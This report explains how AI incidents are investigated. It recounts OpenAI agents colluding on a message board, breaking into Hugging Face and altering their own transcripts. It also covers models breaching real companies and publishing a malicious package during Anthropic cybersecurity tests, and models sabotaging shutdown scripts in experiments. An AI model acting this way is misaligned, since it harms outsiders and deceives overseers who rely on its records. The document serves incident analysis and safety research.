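Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed a break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs that the agent had left on an outside computing service, and needed AI to process the logs. Elastic, which sells security products, reports that safety filters on commercial AI models blocked the analysis because the logs contained attack code, so Hugging Face used its own analysis agents.

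According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company.

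OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account during its investigation. Three separate matches between the two companies' records make a coincidence very unlikely. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the exchange between the companies as the moment when OpenAI learned it was responsible.

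Responders stopped the tests, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the activity. It shut down another saved version from the same model family on 29 July.

The timeline also showed missed warnings. On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an internal store of software packages as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the store unavailable. OpenAI replaced it, restricted the agents' access and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

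Investigators also had to consider whether the agents could have reached the monitoring records. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. Reading a credential doesn't show that an agent used it to change a log, but investigators still need to corroborate records the agent could have edited with evidence from another source. In this case, Hugging Face could supply that evidence.

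### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

Investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on the board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

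The researchers first had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI initially provided about 285, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the researchers picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

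For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. The researchers could now trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the action that sent them, and six more only to a particular agent. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. From the larger collection, they also learned for the first time that some agents had altered their own records.

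The transcripts lacked times for individual actions. However, agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they asked the computer for the date. The researchers used these moments as fixed points and estimated the times between them with

*t* = *t*₁ + (*k*/*n*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two known times, *n* is the number of steps between them and *k* is the position of the action. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 20 steps later, 14:10, its fifth step would get the time 14:02:30.

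To test the method, the researchers hid known times and estimated them from the others. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to show which workstream came first on a given day, but not which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

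Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers sometimes took a while to notice its errors. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it said the first might have overstated the problem.

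### Evidence about the agents' motives

An agent in ExploitGym must use one specified weakness to break into a target and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it broke in. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved this way, which they did not intend.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, partly because they hardly needed stolen answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.

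OpenAI had not included that check, so any of the agents could have submitted a calculated flag and passed. But they expected the check and spent days looking for ways to deceive it. By 10 July, most messages on the board were about this. They hoped that other agents' ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would reveal how the scoring worked.

The researchers also had an AI analyst examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several motives:

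| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analyst had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring system for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The two leading motives are also hard to separate, because a record of a successful run could reveal both the answer and how the system scored it.

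The agent that had founded the board started the search for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July, after finding a restricted collection of another model's attempts at a similar test. That fits either motive. OpenAI's report is closer to Hugging Face's view on this point, since it says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

Hugging Face worked mainly from the agents' actions, and an agent that downloads private test files looks much the same whether it wants the answers or clues about scoring. The transcripts support the scoring explanation for most of the agents that joined on 11 July, but the 60% figure is a rough estimate. The motive matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking, while removing the impossible tasks might have.

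### Training as a possible cause

The agents' goals on 11 July do not explain why so many of them would break into another company's systems, which OpenAI traces to training. In its account, an agent in a training run on 8 May could not open files that its task required, and tried to reach the internet through the package store. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own.

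OpenAI says that it trained the research model while this message board existed, and that the training was designed to improve persistence and collaboration between agents. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an article carried by NASCUS, an association of American credit union regulators, adds that some of the tasks in May were impossible to solve without hacking or other misbehaviour.

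If an agent completed a task with help from the board, reinforcement learning would have rewarded it for using the board as well as for the answer. OpenAI's researchers also found that the models probed their surroundings for weaknesses increasingly often as training went on.

Training is a likely cause, because the early episodes closely resemble the later ones and the explanation fits how training works. But Wijk and colleagues could not check this, because the agreed scope of their work excluded the origins of the behaviour. They also could not investigate one OpenAI researcher's claim that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed one another's requests.

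Training may not be the only cause. The tests ran without the filters that OpenAI normally uses to stop dangerous hacking. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they did not test this. The next section, on weighing causes, considers whether a missing filter counts as a cause or only as a missed chance to stop the attack.

### Altered and missing records

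At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that agents deliberately altered, so those entries do not match what happened. The researchers' search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher. All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to recognise.

The investigators could have missed a more skilful alteration, but they consider a large hidden one unlikely because they would expect to have found some of intermediate size too. They also found many attempts to change older entries but no successful ones. The aim the agents stated in their reasoning was to mislead the automated scoring system, not human readers.

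Most transcripts also lack some of the agent's activity. Some end too early, and others lost material when the agent's computing environment reset. In one case, an agent read messages it had sent before a reset and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained wide control over the system that stored the messages. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had succeeded in editing or deleting messages, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

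These problems affect some conclusions more than others. The break-in also appears in Hugging Face's records, and a few altered entries would hardly change the count of about 700 participants. A claim that depends on one tool result in one transcript is much less reliable.

### Chain of thought as evidence

A chain of thought is most useful when the same action could have several explanations. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, a judgment he based on its actions.

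Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task. They found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

An agent's reasoning can also reveal decisions that leave no trace in a server log. One agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but a third vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Hugging Face could not have learned about either decision from its own systems.

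The researchers also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human. They found between three and six, but none of them did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to report, though they did not look for one.

Measurements like these depend heavily on the definition used. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier, looser definitions gave about 50%. About 7% of the agents succeeded in altering them. Reporting only one of these numbers could make the same agents look much more or less dangerous.

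A chain of thought can also contain false statements. The agents' reasoning about the scoring system was detailed and consistent but wrong. The agent that founded the message board reasoned that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, when its own messages had inspired them. Such passages are good evidence of the assumptions an agent acted on, but investigators need other records to check whether those assumptions were true.

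Omissions from an agent's written reasoning are harder to detect. An AI analyst found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. Perhaps the agents seldom tried to avoid detection, but they could also have reasoned about it without writing it down, or the analyst could have missed the signs. The agents seemed to assume that the scoring system would not look at their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they note that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If a developer penalised certain thoughts, a model could learn to stop writing them down but continue the behaviour.

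Investigators can test for omissions in a model's reasoning if they can run the model. They might plant a hint in a task, measure how often it changes the model's answer, and check how often the reasoning mentions it. If the hint changes many answers but the reasoning rarely mentions it, the chain of thought is a poor guide to that kind of influence. Nobody could run this test on the main model in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and, by its own account, even its researchers could not use it. This protected outsiders but also ruled out any replay during the investigation.

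Readers of the published report have less evidence than the researchers did. The researchers' private version contained more than 100 original passages of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to print 30, so they paraphrased the others.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July onwards. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, which excluded the training episodes in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the failure of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report covers the events before and after the attack on Hugging Face. For those periods, readers depend mostly on the company's account.

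OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The researchers state at the start of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI gave several rounds of comments on the drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

On the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objects that the researchers could not use the model responsible for 95% of the activity. The commenter also calls it "laughably unacceptable" to rely on a model involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts, at least if such models were really scheming together. Another commenter replies that OpenAI let the researchers return twice when the data turned out to be insufficient.

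The report's authors concede much of this criticism but stand by their conclusions. They say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them, although they noticed no specific lie, and that they could not have done the work in the available time without AI. They took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of its computing credits. They also acknowledge that some of their decisions about wording and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders.

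The critics' objection is strongest for the findings about motives and deception, which depend on OpenAI's data and on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of it. It is weaker for the main events, which Hugging Face reconstructed from separate evidence. The repeated visits also count in the researchers' favour, because the researchers found and reported the gap in their data themselves, and OpenAI then supplied most of the missing data.

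The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's July proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The investigators would establish what the agents did and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes.

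The investigation at OpenAI provided only part of the access that METR considers necessary:

| Access METR asks for | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
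| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and compare the results, for the most thorough investigations | Outside the agreed scope |

The items that could test OpenAI's explanation about training are missing. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

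## How can a fault, a misconfiguration, interference and an unintended goal be told apart?

To tell a fault, a misconfiguration, outside interference and an unintended goal apart, investigators can check whether the behaviour recurs, how it responds to new instructions and obstacles, and what traces it leaves. They usually need more than one test to identify the cause.

### What each cause predicts

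| Cause | Recurrence | New instructions | Obstacles | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Irregular, or tied to conditions such as heat or load | Usually no effect | The system stops or repeats the same error | Error messages, corrupted values, sensors that disagree |
| Misconfiguration | Whenever the same settings meet the same conditions | The behaviour ends if the instructions were the wrong setting | The system usually stops or reports an error | A setting, file or permission that differs from the intended one |
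| Outside interference | While the attacker is active or the planted material remains | No effect on false signals, but a firmer rule may defeat a planted instruction | The attacker may change methods | A message missing from the operator's records, or foreign text in the inputs |
| Unintended goal | In different tasks that offer the same outcome | The behaviour may persist or take another form | The system tries other routes to the same outcome | Similar choices across many runs, sometimes with matching reasoning |

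Recurrence does not reliably distinguish a software fault from a misconfiguration, because some bugs recur as consistently as the effects of a wrong setting. For example, two Amazon drones running the same new software fell within four minutes of each other in Oregon. A wrong setting can also do no harm for months and then cause a single failure when conditions change, such as when an election fills a news feed with politics.

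How a system responds to an obstacle is more informative. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical news service blocks its politics feed. If someone had selected the wrong feed, the service would publish nothing or report an error. If training had taught it to seek clicks, it might pick political stories out of the business feeds instead. But persistence alone doesn't prove an unintended goal, because an agent doing exactly the task its user set will also try other routes, as OpenAI's agent did when it looked for health spending figures in Australia's Medicare portal.

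### Where in the chain a cause acts

The four families describe the kind of problem that occurred. Ezell and colleagues instead sort causes by where they act, which helps when several contributed to an incident. They drew on aviation, where investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake.

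*System factors* are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its system prompt and its scaffolding. *Contextual factors* vary with each use and include the task, the tools and the available information. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in how the agent handles a task. It may overlook or misunderstand an input, choose badly between actions or carry out the chosen action wrongly. System and contextual factors give rise to these errors, so a report that ends with "the agent misunderstood" leaves out part of the explanation.

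Suppose investigators find that the news service's system prompt asks for "the stories that matter most to our readers" but never mentions business. That omission is a system factor. The contextual factors are that, on the night in question, the business feed returned nothing because its supplier had capped the number of requests, and election results filled the general feed.

The transcript shows that the model detected the empty feed, so it made no error of observation. It interpreted "readers" as everyone in the region who could vote, an error of understanding, and never considered publishing nothing, an error of decision. It then wrote and published the items correctly.

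The operator could prevent a repeat by rewording the prompt, paying for more requests or making the service stop when a feed is empty. Of the four families, this case is mainly misconfiguration. If a stranger had planted the political stories in the feed, the prompt would still be a system factor and the model's errors might be the same, but the case would also involve outside interference.

Investigators can use the framework to generate hypotheses, but they still need evidence to choose between them. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Outsiders can tell from public information that the filters failed, but not whether Copilot's model failed to recognise the hidden text as hostile or recognised it and complied anyway.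 Better labelling of untrusted text might fix the first problem but do little about the second.

### The drone calculation

Evidence often favours one cause without excluding the others. Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine such evidence:

*P*(cause | evidence) = *P*(cause) × *P*(evidence | cause) / *P*(evidence)

The investigator starts with a prior for each cause, which is its probability before seeing the evidence. The investigator then multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that cause were the true one, and divides each result by the sum of all four so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

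In the case of the hypothetical delivery drone, the drone's log has a command that the ground station's log lacks. Investigators then put the flight controller on a bench, disconnect its radio and feed it the stored mission and the recorded sensor data. It makes the same turn. All the figures below are invented:

| | Fault | Misconfiguration | Interference | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
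| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of a command in the drone's log alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| Probability after the log entry | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood that the bench replay reproduces the turn | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the replay | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The products in the third row add up to 0.150, so the probability of interference is 0.090 divided by 0.150, or 0.60. At that point an investigator might reasonably suspect an intruder. The replay lowers the probability to 0.11, because a stranger's radio message could not have reached the bench. The remaining 0.11 covers other kinds of interference, such as an attacker altering the stored mission before take-off. Misconfiguration is now the most likely explanation, at 0.65, so investigators should next compare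 the mission file with the operator's copy.

If the drone had not turned in the bench replay, the probability of interference would have risen to about 0.79, so the replay was worth doing whatever the result.

The result also depends on the priors. None of the completed drone investigations described earlier traced a movement to a stranger's command, so a prior of 0.15 for interference may be too high. If that prior is 0.03 and the others rise in proportion, the log entry raises the probability of interference only to about 0.21.

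The calculation assumes that exactly one of the four hypotheses is true. If the operator had left message signatures switched off and a stranger had exploited this, both misconfiguration and interference would be true. Investigators could add that combination as a fifth hypothesis with its own figures. None of the four covers the case where the operator sent the command and has forgotten doing so or is lying.

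The calculation also assumes that the log entry and the replay are independent once the cause is known. That assumption fails if one detail of a fault explains both. Suppose corrupted memory made the drone read an old message as a new command, and the memory is still corrupted during the bench replay. Among faults that create such a log entry, the chance of reproducing the turn might be 0.80 instead of 0.30. With that change, the probability of a fault rises to 0.37 and the probability of a misconfiguration falls to 0.50.

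Neither piece of evidence does much to show whether an unintended goal was the cause, and the probability of that only rose from 0.05 to 0.06. Investigators would need a test whose result is much more likely under an unintended goal than under the other causes.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Training can produce an unintended goal in two well-known ways. In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies the stated objective without producing the outcome its designers wanted. For example, a news system rewarded for clicks might write misleading headlines. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the feedback is correct, but the system learns a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. If every delivery pad in a drone's training images had an orange square, the drone might learn to land on orange squares and later turn towards one painted in a car park.

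Ezell and colleagues list both problems among their system factors. One is feedback that specifies an undesirable proxy goal, such as winning human approval, and the other is a learning method that does not robustly teach the intended goal. The news service therefore needs a better score, while the drone needs more varied training.

Anthropic found mild specification gaming when it examined the training of Mythos 5. An automated classifier flagged about 2 to 3% of training episodes as cases where the model recognised a constraint and then justified working around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the justification was roughly that the tests would not check for compliance. In one, the model decided that force-quitting a program technically broke the rules, but that only the final file would count.

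Investigators can look for different responses to tell these goals from a misread instruction:

- If the system misread an instruction, clearer wording should end the behaviour.
- If it is gaming a score, the behaviour should follow the score. Closing the loophole in the scoring and retraining should remove the shortcut, even with the wording unchanged.
- If it learned the wrong goal, the behaviour should follow the misleading cue. Investigators could move the orange square in simulated camera images and see whether the drone follows it.

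The wording test can mislead because a system may have learned both an unintended goal and to obey explicit prohibitions. A clear ban would then stop the behaviour in the situations it covers, but the behaviour could return in a situation nobody thought to mention.

### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, put language models in a simulated computer environment and gave them a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

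This looked like possible evidence of an unintended goal of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 reanalysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested whether conflicting instructions could explain it. In their version, the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep requesting tasks and then submit all the answers. A shutdown in the middle would make that impossible. They ran 1,000 episodes of each variant:

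| Instructions or situation | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Warned of a possible shutdown and told to comply | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same precedence, and told that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown requested after the answers were in | 100% |

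Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than immediately requesting the next task as non-compliance, including saving results or submitting answers early. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of episodes. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. In some of the 16% of episodes where Gemini did not comply after the warning, though, it tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run.

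With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs. Palisade had also tried clearer wording in a follow-up study, but some resistance remained. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own environment and found that it worked less well than theirs. Compliance evidently depends on details of phrasing that a user might not think important.

A strong survival drive should have produced some resistance after the model finished the maths, and more when it faced replacement. Neither happened, so a drive to finish the task explains the results better, and Palisade's researchers agree that this drive was largely responsible. Full compliance in 1,000 runs does not rule out, at 95% confidence, a resistance rate of up to 0.3%.

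Another weakness of the test, which more runs would not fix, is that Gemini may not have treated the scenario as real. It wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance warning, and in 89% of a smaller group with one. If the model did not believe the threat of replacement, its compliance shows less about how it would respond to a real one.

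A participant in a course project run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, repeated the comparison in December 2025, using Palisade's code and o4-mini. When instructed to allow the shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's test of the same condition. With instructions based on the Google DeepMind ones, it never resisted, although a true rate of 2 or 3% could easily produce no cases in 100 runs. The participant changed the system prompt, the user's request and the framing of the questions at the same time, so the replication can't show which change mattered.

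Later findings may be harder to explain by a conflict between finishing a task and stopping. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026), Yang groups cases in which models protected other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive, by inflating those models' scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. Yang offers the grouping as a way to organise the findings, and each case would still need its own test with altered instructions.

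### Three breached organisations

Anthropic's 2026 incidents involved both a misconfiguration and conduct by the models that the misconfiguration does not explain. They happened in cybersecurity tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden flag. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

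In four runs of one exercise, Opus 4.7 had trouble with its fictional target and found a real company with nearly the same name. It broke in and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

Mythos 5 found written instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's leaked credentials to enter its database.

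An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a third company's systems. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models had arguably been reasonable to think everything they found was simulated. In September it withdrew much of this assessment because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributed the conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

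Anthropic based the new assessment partly on replays with edited transcripts. These produced different results for different models:

- **Opus 4.7** acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. The model already accepted that the company was real, and its assumption that it had permission seems to have mattered more.
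- **Mythos 5** mentioned that its surroundings might be real in about 11% of replays from the point where it chose its plan. With added signs of reality, this rose to 88%, but it took the harmful route about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It abandoned that route only when an explicit line stated that the system was on the public internet.
- **The internal research model** stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had originally stopped. Its restraint, which Anthropic had cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism, may have been luck.

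The replays don't reproduce the incidents perfectly, because another Claude model had to invent the responses of outside systems and most of each transcript already contained the original model's earlier choices. Comparisons between altered and unaltered replays are more reliable than the individual percentages.

Replays also show how the broken test contributed. When Anthropic gave the internal model a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. In a fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a misconfiguration prevented it. The model then broke into another organisation's machine.

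The misconfiguration was necessary for these break-ins, since no model could have reached a real company from an isolated test. But models placed in the same position behaved differently. In replays of the point where Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, it held back about 23% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 held back every time. The environment was the same, so that difference must come from the models. However, Opus 5 almost never held back on the internal model's transcript, so this doesn't establish that it is safer in general.

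An investigator can report what would probably have happened without each cause. Assigning a percentage of the blame to the misconfiguration makes little sense. If isolating the test would have prevented every breach and a different model would have prevented most of them, the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

The same reasoning applies to missing filters, including those that OpenAI switched off before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the filters would have stopped the harm, their absence is one of its causes, but it does not explain why the models attempted the attack. Anthropic found that its usual cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. They would also have blocked the exercises almost at the start, because the instructions described an attack. Isolation is therefore a more practical remedy for such tests than leaving the filters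 on.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it, too, accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. Investigators who rely on a model's reasoning to identify a cause could make the same mistake.

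### Who gains from each label

The label "misconfiguration" suits a developer, because correcting a network setting is cheaper than retraining or withdrawing a model. The label also moves some responsibility to the company that built the test. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin says the company later walked this back.

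Anthropic's September assessment went against the company's own interest in that respect, which makes it more credible. But outsiders still depend on Anthropic for most of the evidence. In August, a letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar put the words "misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration" in quotation marks. In a follow-up letter, Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its claim about safeguards while it withheld the logs. The company has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access for an investigation.

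Blaming outside interference makes an operator look like a victim, or at least shifts the blame to a rogue individual, as in xAI's explanation of Grok's altered prompt. A drone operator may prefer to call an incident a fault, which suggests that the manufacturer is responsible. Attributing an incident to an unintended goal supports critics who want stricter controls on AI companies, but it can also make a product seem impressively powerful. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* quotes the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, who warns that companies using such incidents for marketing and fundraising "are playing with fire", because victims could file criminal complaints.

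News outlets have their own reasons to prefer a striking label. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, suggests an escape, although the models used internet access that the test had left open. The Next Web later described the incidents as a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures. All four occurred in one partner's tests, but that description omits how the models differed in the replays.

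The recorded cause of an incident can also become outdated. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry dated 1 September, describes a malfunction due to misconfiguration, but Anthropic revised its assessment later that month. Anyone counting causes from such entries needs to check whether later findings have changed the recorded cause.

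### Does an AI's "goal" explain anything?

Ezell and colleagues use terms such as "understanding" and "decision-making" to classify observable errors, without assuming a human-like mind. An investigator can use "goal" in the same way. Saying that a system has a goal then means predicting that it will reach the same outcome by another route if its usual one is blocked. A drone that veers left because of a jammed control surface won't take another route to the same place if its path is blocked.

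In the shutdown experiments, "the model is trying to finish the maths" was a more useful explanation than a list of the model's actions. It predicted that Gemini would comply once the problems were answered, whereas "the model is trying to survive" predicted that it would not. Goal and ambiguity can both help explain the behaviour here, because the user gave the model the goal of finishing and the ambiguous instructions left open how far it should go to achieve it.

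A reader of the Google DeepMind analysis objected that the results still illustrate *instrumental convergence*, in which many different goals give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown. The reader argued that clear instructions merely outweighed this reasoning, which could reappear wherever no instruction applies. A co-author of the analysis replied that the models may have resisted shutdown only because it would have stopped them from finishing their task. The co-author thought the experiments neither show nor rule out that models learn in training a general tendency to preserve themselves whatever the task.

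The experiments fit either a general tendency to prevent shutdown or a task-specific one. If a model had an easy way to prevent shutdown, but no unfinished task and no instruction about shutdown, only a general tendency would sometimes lead the model to use it. The control experiment came close to these conditions, but the user explicitly asked for the shutdown.

Mythos 5's goal is less useful for explaining part of its behaviour. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope directly before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The goal of finding the flag was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue. This suggests repeating the limits throughout a long task instead of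 stating them only at the beginning.

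## What should an incident report record?

Investigators can run the tests in the previous section only if somebody kept the right records before the incident. They can't replay a run without the original model and inputs, or check a claimed command without the ground station's log. A good report therefore answers the questions an investigator will ask, or states who holds the evidence. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes this approach to logging. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* explains that each decision about what to record and how long to keep it should relate to a concrete question someone will need to answer during an incident.

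### From questions to fields

| Question | What the report should record |
|---|---|
| What could the system properly do? | The task, standing instructions and permissions, and who approved each |
| What did it do? | Its actions in order, with times from at least two independent clocks |
| Who or what told it to? | The source of each instruction, and whether anyone verified the sender |
| What was running? | Versions of the model, system prompt, software and permissions, with recent changes |
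| What information did it have? | Sensor readings, documents, web pages and tool results |
| Whom did it affect? | Harm, exposure and clean-up costs, including those of outsiders |
| Why did it happen? | Each cause considered, the evidence for and against it, and a level of confidence |
| What remains unknown? | Missing, damaged or altered records, and who might hold copies |

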